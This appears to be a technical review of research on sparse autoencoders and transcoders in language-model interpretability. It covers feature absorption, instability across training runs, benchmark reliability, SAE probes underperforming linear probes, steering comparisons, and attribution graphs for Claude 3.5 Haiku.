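In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues also found a latent that agreed well with a probe for words starting with S, scoring 0.81 out of 1, but was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Switching that latent off lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, but removing its small component along the probe's direction eliminated the effect. So the latent for "short" was supplying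 the information that the word starts with S.

The average absorption rate across many dictionaries reached about 0.35 and was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates are specific to spelling and depend on three thresholds the researchers set by hand.

### Different dictionaries, different units

Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents could be the basic units of a network's activations. Such units would have to be unique, complete and indivisible.

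"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether an SAE's dictionary is complete and whether its latents can be divided. When latents from a large dictionary that resembled nothing in a smaller one were added to the smaller one, squared error fell by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The second test used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained to reconstruct the 49,152 latent directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Many latents therefore look like combinations of simpler ones.

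Sparse autoencoders can be expected to combine properties that often occur together, because one latent for the combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents. But the meta-SAE analysis covered only the latents' directions, and Shi and colleagues note that it does not show whether the simpler pieces are any closer to the units the network uses.

Uniqueness is easier to test, by training the same SAE twice from different random starting points. Two latents count as the same if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7, which is far above chance in a layer with hundreds of dimensions. Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of the latents in one small dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% recurred in SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites that figure and reports 44 to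 68% in its own tests of ten models.

These experiments used different models, dictionary sizes and training objectives, so their figures don't all measure the same rate. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the original penalty agree more across runs than TopK SAEs. Still, if a latent appears in only one run, its description partly reflects the SAE's random initialization.

The instability may be less damaging than it appears from the lower figures. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur carry most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns, and together they tend to span the same subspace in each run even though their individual directions differ. The network could then determine the subspace but not the individual latents within it.

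### What the dictionary leaves out

Whatever the latents fail to rebuild is the residual error. Engels and colleagues measured how it shrinks with dictionary size at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of latents. On this curve, a dictionary with 16,384 latents leaves 31% unexplained and one with about a million leaves 22%. If the curve continued for ever, no dictionary would get below 18.6%, though that limit is an extrapolation and not something anyone has measured.

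The error is also partly systematic. Engels and colleagues predicted its squared size from the original activations with a simple linear fit that explained 70 to 95% of the variation. Larger dictionaries did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so making the dictionary wider does not remove the pattern.

Some of the structure that sparse autoencoders miss affects what the model does. In Marks and colleagues' experiments on subject-verb agreement, removing the autoencoders' error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Their circuits of 100 latents worked only because they left this error in place.

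Other structure may not suit a dictionary of single directions. Engels and colleagues found days and months arranged in circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the plane containing the circle from one prompt into another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. The plane therefore carries the information about the day or month, although the test doesn't show that the model computes with the circle itself.

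An SAE will probably split such a circle into pieces. Suppose seven days lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct all seven. The sparsity penalty for a day at angle θ is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which lies between 1 and about 1.41. If each day has its own latent, the penalty is exactly 1, so the loss is lower with seven latents for days than with four that describe the circle. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of splitting in Llama-3.1-8B, where most of the dictionaries they tested represented years with some latents for decades and others for final digits.

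Squared error also gives weight to directions that vary a lot, whether or not they affect the network's output. At one location in a model, Braun and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance. Replacing the values along this direction, at any position after the first token, barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output instead of the activations used two latents for the direction.

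Training sparse autoencoders only to preserve the network's output produced latents that differed from run to run, and the modified network computed its answers differently from the original. Adding a loss term that also kept later activations close to the originals made the latents stable again.

### Dictionaries with random directions

These failures leave open how much an SAE's latents depend on the network and how much on the procedure that produces them. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

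When some artificial features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, but still explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. The implications of these recovery rates for language models are less clear, since the artificial features occurred independently of one another and TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations.

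Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with controls that could not learn properly. The first control kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values. The second let training change the directions, but only while each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed above a limit, usually 0.8. The third kept the encoder fixed at random values.

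On automated interpretability, the controls scored nearly as well as the trained SAEs (0.87 against 0.90). In this test, one language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The controls scored 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 on detecting a named property from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

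These pairs of numbers make the controls look stronger than any one of them was. The results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show the difference:

| Dictionary | variance explained | detection from one latent | causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| directions within cosine 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| directions within cosine 0.95 of a random start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
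| directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The control that did best at detection, which had fixed directions, scored only 0.55 on causal editing. This score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5, so the control was barely better than that.

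The control that matched the trained SAE on editing let each direction turn from its random starting point as long as the cosine between them stayed at or above 0.8. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, but this limit still lets it turn far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The control therefore shows that latents don't need to point exactly at features to score well, but not that learning is unnecessary. The stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with the feature, so the scores in that row are more troubling for SAEs.

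Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 detection comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with fixed random directions did clearly worse than trained ones on a more demanding causal test from Makelov and colleagues. The test uses a prompt about Mary and John and a second prompt with, for example, a different name. Researchers look for a few latents to remove from the first prompt's activations, and a few to add, so that the model behaves as though it had received the second prompt. They don't need to interpret the latents and can choose different ones for every prompt.

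This test probably gives a different result because it limits the number of changes. Makelov and colleagues note that editing is trivial if activations are sums of many random directions and the experimenter can change many of them. The trained directions must therefore contain information about the task that random ones lack. But the trained SAEs controlled the model less well than a dictionary built from labelled examples, and the evidence comes from one task in one small model.

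### A benchmark that could not rank its own dictionaries

If the usual tests can't distinguish trained directions from partly random ones, they may also be poor at showing which SAE is better. Most comparisons of SAE designs rely on SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025), which includes more than 200 dictionaries and eight measures of quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the SAEBench evaluations.

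He first ran each evaluation five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. A difference between two scores was reliable only if it reached 0.016 for automated interpretability or 0.035 for detection from one latent. By this standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability between the trained SAEs and the random controls would be real, but the 0.03 gap in detection could be chance. This comparison is rough because the thresholds come from a different dictionary.

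Two of the measures had a worse problem than noise. Spurious correlation removal starts from a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the experimenter switches off the latents linked to gender. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one class, such as a profession, damages the probe for that class more than the probes for others. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that training made the dictionary worse.

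Chanin also built artificial data with 16,384 known features, and a dictionary containing 4,096 of them with exactly the right values. Shi and colleagues report that the spurious correlation removal measure ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The audit recommends dropping both measures.

The remaining measures differed reliably between very different SAEs but not between similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measurements showed differences between the variants that exceeded random variation, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored highest in each of the three training runs. Researchers who improved SAEs by repeatedly keeping whichever variant scored higher may often have been choosing based on random variation.

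A version of the detection test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable measure apart from reconstruction. But Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against known features, because artificial data contain no words to describe and no facts to edit. For those two tests, the audit shows only that the scores are repeatable.

### What better training can repair

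Matryoshka training is the main fix for absorption. The smallest nested dictionary contains only a few latents and is trained to reconstruct the activation without the others, so if a general latent fails to fire where it should, a specific latent outside that dictionary can't make up for it.

In the "short" example, suppose the small dictionary contains only latent 1. On "short" it produces (1 − δ)w₁, with squared error 1 + δ². Training now adds p₁₁(1 + δ²) to the loss for this error, while the penalty still falls by λp₁₁δ. The total is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, latent 1 would keep 90% of its value on "short" instead of losing all of it. The nesting therefore reduces absorption in this example but does not eliminate it.

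In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs showed less absorption at the same sparsity, and they were the only design compared whose absorption didn't grow with dictionary size. Chanin left the absorption measure out of his audit because it detects only one kind of fault. Researchers impose the hierarchy, however, and Shi and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the network uses one. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the designs that recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

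Delisle and Tan traced a different group of failures to massive activations, enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well will score highly on explained variance whatever else it misses. In GPT-2, the direction holds 97% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs it exactly but misses 14% of the remaining 3% still explains 99.6% of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported figure was 99.96%, although the SAE missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

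TopK SAEs can also rebuild the direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) with a value of 10 reconstructs the activation exactly. So do two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of about 8.3, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions fit within a budget of 64 latents, and each training run may learn a different set.

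Switching off one latent in the pair disturbs the model because nothing then cancels the other's second coordinate. This makes the switched-off latent look very important. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's performance, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. For 50 latents chosen at random, the average was about 27.

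The original sparsity penalty favors the simpler of the two solutions, because its values add up to 10 rather than about 16.7. TopK removed this penalty, which had caused shrinkage, but that also removed a reason to prefer the simpler solution. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the values back to TopK, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed.

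Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 34%. For an existing dictionary, excluding latents that partly align with the direction from the ranking gave similar agreement without retraining. Latents selected this way were also somewhat more useful. Swapping a few of them switched a model's choice between "is" and "are" as intended in 32% of cases for Pythia-1.4B, 9% for GPT-2 and 4% for Qwen, compared with none before.

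The instability of the most important latents and inflated reports of explained variance therefore look repairable, but instability across the whole dictionary does not, because the share of all latents that recur stayed between 44% and 68%. Much of the error outside the main direction also remained, and in most models the remedy reduced it by less than 5%. Absorption can occur whenever one feature implies another, so removing one large direction would not prevent it. The "short" latent, the closest results for random controls and most of the benchmark audit also come from Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in which Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were already stable.

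## How sparse autoencoders lost to simple probes in 2025

An SAE might split some features, miss others and still be useful. Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against a language model's true features, so by early 2025 several teams were comparing SAEs with simpler methods on downstream tasks, which are practical jobs that people can describe without mentioning interpretability.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers had mostly judged SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error, which are easy to improve without understanding a network any better. They listed three studies in which an SAE had helped with a hard practical task, each about a single example, and knew of only two in which an SAE had failed.

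SAEs seemed well suited to probing. If latents match the features a network uses, a property such as harmful intent should depend on only a few of them. A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights to fit, one per coordinate, and can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to 20 latents should be less prone to this. Researchers still expected the ordinary probe to win on examples like those in its training set, but they expected the latents to do better out of distribution, on examples of a different kind.

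### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this idea in March 2025. Their team had trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries. In an earlier progress update, the team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs.

The task was to detect whether the user of a chat model wanted help with something harmful. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The researchers rewrote some harmful prompts in ways that can get around a model's refusals, and still labelled them harmful if the model complied. They turned others into innocent requests while keeping the original text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other collections and included kinds of rewriting absent from the training set.

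They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. About 20 latents together could fit it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted they would do better.

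One possible explanation was that the SAEs had not been trained on the model's own conversations. Training them further on chat data closed about half the gap, and several variations on this training made no clear difference.

### Why the latents did worse

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations and guessed that more than one was true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features. The latents may approximate the features poorly, or the dictionary may lack some of them. The dictionary may also represent misleading patterns as well as relevant ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the relevant ones.

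If the first explanation is right, even a perfect dictionary could lose to a probe. Suppose a property is the sum of 200 independent features with equal variance. Ignoring interference, a linear probe can recover the whole sum from one direction, while the best 20 latents explain only 10% of its variance. Harmful intent can't be this spread out, because about 20 latents were enough on familiar prompts.

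The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe can use every latent instead of only 20, and it would match the ordinary probe if the dictionary were perfect. It scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, which raises the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 0.1% to about 5%. After the extra chat training, the gap was still 0.039. At least part of the failure therefore came from these particular SAEs, which discarded information in the activations.

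The SAEs did help the team clean its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the SAEs were.

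### 113 datasets and four hard conditions

Harmful intent might have been an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one statement follows from another. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.

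The researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other five methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. The separate test data matter because when someone tries many SAEs and reports the best test score, some will look good by luck.

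When data were plentiful and the classes balanced, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes to the options can lower the score because the probe that does best on the validation data may do worse than another on the test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways that they thought might favour SAEs:

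- Scarce data: the probes had between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels were wrong.
- Covariate shift: the test examples differed in form from the training examples, for example by being in another language. This condition covered eight datasets.

With scarce data or imbalanced classes, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets. In the other two conditions, the validation data don't resemble the test data, so they can't be used to choose a method. The researchers instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both conditions.

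A latent can fail such a test and still match a feature of the network. In one dataset, the task was to recognise sentences that mention a living room. One latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. This latent may well correctly pick out a feature for the English phrase "living room", which is narrower than the property the researchers wanted to detect.

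### Early gains and stronger baselines

Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each latent's highest value in the prompt, whereas most probes use only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on a random selection of their datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets when they used the highest values, up from 2.2% with the last token alone.

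But the baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had given their baseline the highest value of each coordinate of the activations, which sounds equivalent but works poorly, because single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, a probe whose output is

Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v)

where xₜ holds the activations at position t and the weights aₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q over all positions. Training finds both v, the direction to read, and q, which determines which positions count most. The SAE win rate then fell to 8.7%.

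Simple probes could also find the problems in datasets that sparse autoencoders had revealed. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and it flagged many sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labeled as grammatical. In a sample of 1,000, a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. The researchers later found that logistic regression flags such sentences too. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation scored 0.82 at telling the two apart, because the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. Logistic regression, applied to ordinary text, was also most active on punctuation.

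SAEs still had some advantages over probes. On the mislabelled sentences, the grammar latent matched the corrected labels much more often than the linear probe did, probably because the probe was trained on the faulty labels. Public catalogues already describe many latents, which saves researchers work. A list of latents can also show several patterns in a dataset, while a single probe shows only the strongest.

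Kantamneni and colleagues also found little sign that better training was making SAEs more competitive. Among eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on both detecting a concept and steering, which means changing what a model writes so that the text includes a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. To score steering, a language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

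3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is 1.5 for grades of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any grade is zero. These are average scores across two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | detection (0.5 is guessing) | steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
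| SAE, latent chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting means asking the model, and LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small additional matrices. Difference in means uses the direction from the average activation on texts without the concept to the average on texts with it.

Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from inaccurate descriptions of their latents. Choosing the latent using labelled examples, instead of its published description, raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar mistake in a latent that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

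Better selection did not help with steering, where SAEs did far worse than prompting and LoRA but better than linear probes. The direction that best separates two groups of activations is evidently not always a good direction to push them in.

### Choosing better latents to steer with

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that Wu and colleagues had underestimated SAEs. They matched latents with user-assigned tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also chose a separate intervention strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. Average steering scores on several forums were about as high as the score Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but prompting was still better.

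The comparison with LoRA is biased in favour of the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent, and they took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their SAE method also needs labelled posts, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring an SAE.

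Jørgensen and Hansen selected the latents mainly by which posts activated them, and amplifying a latent tended to make the model write about the topic of those posts. Dropping a step that selected latents by their effect on the output made little difference. Many of these latents therefore influence the model in the way their labels suggest, even though asking the model is a better way to get the same text.

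If understanding a latent makes it easier to use, SAEs with more interpretable latents should also steer better. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering performance. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two rankings was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this coefficient is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

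Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. They report a 52.5% improvement over the best earlier selection method, but they got that figure by subtracting one percentage gain over unselected latents from another. Calculated directly from their scores, the improvement is 41%, 37% and 13% in the three models. For the selected latents, the rank coefficient fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

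This weakens the case for using interpretability scores to choose an SAE for steering. Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs, so their result doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within a single SAE steer better. They also measured interpretability with an automated test, and Korznikov and colleagues had found that partly random dictionaries score nearly as well on it as trained ones. A better measure of interpretability might correlate more closely with steering performance.

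### What Google DeepMind deprioritised

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also had results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Wu and colleagues on steering, and Farrell and colleagues on removing knowledge from a model. These studies were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both Smith's and Kantamneni's probing projects. The two had also helped develop SAEs, so they had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

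The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment and exploring other directions", where fundamental research meant work to understand and improve SAEs. It gave no end date and described the change as "at least for the short term". It said it might return to SAEs if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the main problems.

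The Google DeepMind team said SAEs would still "remain a tool in our toolkit", especially for exploring mysterious failures in models, and also recommended them for finding spurious correlations in datasets. Google DeepMind later released a second set of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2.

Smith and colleagues also thought that methods built on SAEs, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They advised people still working on SAEs to study why SAEs fail on practical tasks, instead of making small improvements to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

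### The dispute over downstream tasks

Researchers can train an SAE without labels and look through its latents for properties nobody thought to test. Most of the 2025 comparisons instead started from a named concept with labeled examples, which training a probe requires. These results are therefore less discouraging for someone who wants to discover unexpected features than for someone who wants a detector for harmful prompts.

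The dataset errors come closest to a test of discovery, but they are hard to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that linear probes could reveal the same faults, although they had first noticed both faults by looking at SAE latents. A baseline that finds a problem is much easier to design when you already know what the problem is. The results show that an SAE was not necessary, but not that the researchers would have found the faults as quickly without one.

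Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their main experiments also used a single layer, which they chose because the baselines did best there. If a property corresponds to a few clean features at another layer, a sparse probe does much worse at the chosen layer, while a probe on raw activations can still combine many weak signals. Selecting the best layer for each method would have been fairer, though it might not have changed the result.

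Smith and colleagues agreed that a single failure is weak evidence against SAEs, because nobody knows in advance which tasks suit them. But they argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. The successes they knew of mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. They also didn't think SAEs needed to find a network's true features to be worthwhile, since an approximation could be enough to detect deception or debug a model. By that standard, losing on practical tasks is a serious problem even if many latents are real features.

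The tasks are a weaker test of latents as units of description because none of the main comparisons tested whether latents can explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Researchers had originally hoped to use neurons for this kind of explanation.

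## Transcoders and attribution graphs, and what they leave unexplained

An SAE latent describes something in a layer's activations, but not how the network computed it. To explain the computation, researchers have to connect latents before an MLP layer to latents after it. These connections can run through thousands of neurons, each applying a nonlinear function. Researchers can measure one latent's effect on another for a single input, but the effect may differ on another input.

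*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that this latent helps activate a second latent after the MLP layer. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the second latent too, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many texts hides how much the connection matters in any particular text.

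"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" proposed analysing circuits with transcoders, sparse models that imitate an MLP layer. It came out in June 2024, nine months before Google DeepMind's team announced that it was deprioritising research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so the comparisons in which SAEs did worse than linear probes can't have prompted it.

### Imitating a layer

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but a different target. An SAE tries to return the activations it received. A transcoder receives the input x of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output, so training minimises

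‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the z's are the values of its latents. The result is itself an MLP layer, wider than the original but with few active units at a time, and researchers can put it in the original's place.

Each latent reads the residual stream along a fixed encoder direction and writes to it along a fixed decoder direction. If latent A is in an earlier layer than latent B, its direct contribution to B's input at the same token is

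(activation of A) × (decoder direction of A · encoder direction of B)

Only the first factor, A's activation, depends on the text, because the second is computed from the weights alone. In a stream with two dimensions, suppose A writes along (2, 1) and B reads along (1, −0.5). The second factor is then 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, so A adds 4.5 to B's input where its activation is 3, and 0.3 where its activation is 0.2. With SAE latents on either side of an ordinary MLP layer, the second factor would also change with the text, because it would depend on which neurons were active.

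The same multiplication with the token table gives the tokens that directly activate a latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko".

Dunefsky and colleagues used such numbers to work out what a latent responds to without reading any text that activated it. Tracing back from one latent in the ninth layer, they found latents for semicolons at the same position, and for surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier positions. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons between citations. When they then read the texts that activated it, they found such semicolons, for example in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a better test than labelling a latent from its strongest examples, because the prediction could have turned out wrong.

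"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" studies how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. For the MLP layer that matters most in this task, the study kept only the most variable neurons or transcoder latents and switched off the rest. With fewer than 24 units, latents preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised the probability of all years equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

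Researchers have not settled whether transcoders are more accurate than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues tested both on three models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at the same sparsity. However, they chose the learning rate for transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues, who trained both kinds for Gemma Scope, did not find the same advantage. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE, a difference too small to favour either. The better reason to use transcoders is that the connections between their latents are fixed.

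### One latent for several layers

If every layer has its own transcoder, consecutive layers often contain near copies of the same latent, and a path through the network becomes a long chain of these copies. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) shortened these chains with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder's estimate of a layer's MLP output is therefore the sum of contributions from latents at that layer and all earlier layers.

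Researchers at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active at each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Each of its layers works from the imperfect output of earlier layers, so errors build up. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

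To explain a single prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model whose output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. They run the original model on the prompt and add back, at each layer and position, whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns (the proportions in which each head mixes the positions) and the factors that rescale the stream. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the latents explain anything.

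An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt
- the latents active at each position
- the possible output tokens
- error nodes, which carry the differences that the researchers added back

An edge from one latent to another is still the first latent's activation multiplied by a weight. The weight is now a sum over every route between the two through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Freezing makes these routes linear, so the edges into a latent add up to its value before the activation threshold. However, the routes through attention heads depend on the prompt, so their contribution to the weight is no longer fixed.

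Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and lowers the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then read examples for the remaining latents and manually group those with similar roles into supernodes.

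### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming latents together activate latents that raise the probability of the token "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses the Texas latents also contributes.

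Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they inhibited the latents for naming a capital, it answered with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

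The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento. It supports a claim at the fifth level of Shi and colleagues' six-level scale, that an intervention changes behaviour by the claimed route. It is weaker evidence for any particular edge, since the researchers changed whole groups of latents. In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

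Some of the agreement between such experiments and the graph is also guaranteed by the procedure, which holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Effects on latents before that layer therefore have to match the direct effects in the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

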